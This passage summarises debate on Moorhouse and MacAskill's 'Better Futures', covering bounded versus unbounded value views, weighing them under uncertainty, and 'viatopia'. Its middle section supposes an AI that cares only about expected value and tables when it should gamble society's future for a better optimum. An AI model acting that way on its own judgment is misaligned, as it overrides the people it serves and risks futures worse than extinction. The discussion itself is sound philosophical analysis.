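Moorhouse and MacAskill think the last view is too narrow and strange to rely on. Suppose a million galaxies of good things exactly balance a million galaxies of bad ones. On that view, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. But the linear view has odd results too, such as that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit this can seem fanatical, and many people would take it as a reason to reject the view.

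When we are uncertain which view is right, the answer depends on how we compare the views. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. Giving the three equal weight yields about 0.53, which again counts as mostly great. They prefer methods that give the unbounded view more influence, but describe such comparisons as very thorny. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor accepts that views on which a good future is easier to reach are coherent. The same contributor warns against imagining a future as bleak just because it is worth a tiny fraction of the best one, since the people in it could still have wonderful lives.

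*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product model leaves out futures worse than extinction, which are easy to imagine. The omission matters a great deal for an AI deciding whether to leave a lesser peak. The table shows the minimum chance of success that would justify leaving, assuming the best society is worth 100 and the AI cares only about expected value.

| Value of the lesser peak | Value if the attempt fails | Chance of success needed |
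|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | over 50% |
| 1 | 0 | over 1% |
| 1 | −100 | over 50.5% |

If a pleasant society achieves only 1 per cent of the possible value, and failure means at worst losing that 1 per cent, trying for the global optimum is worthwhile even when success is unlikely. But if failure could be as bad as success would be good, the AI needs to be more likely to succeed than fail, however little the local optimum achieves.

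According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than heading straight for a particular ideal. For a society in state 100, this would mean finding out whether state 111 has a value of 100 or 20 before moving there, and keeping the route open in the meantime.
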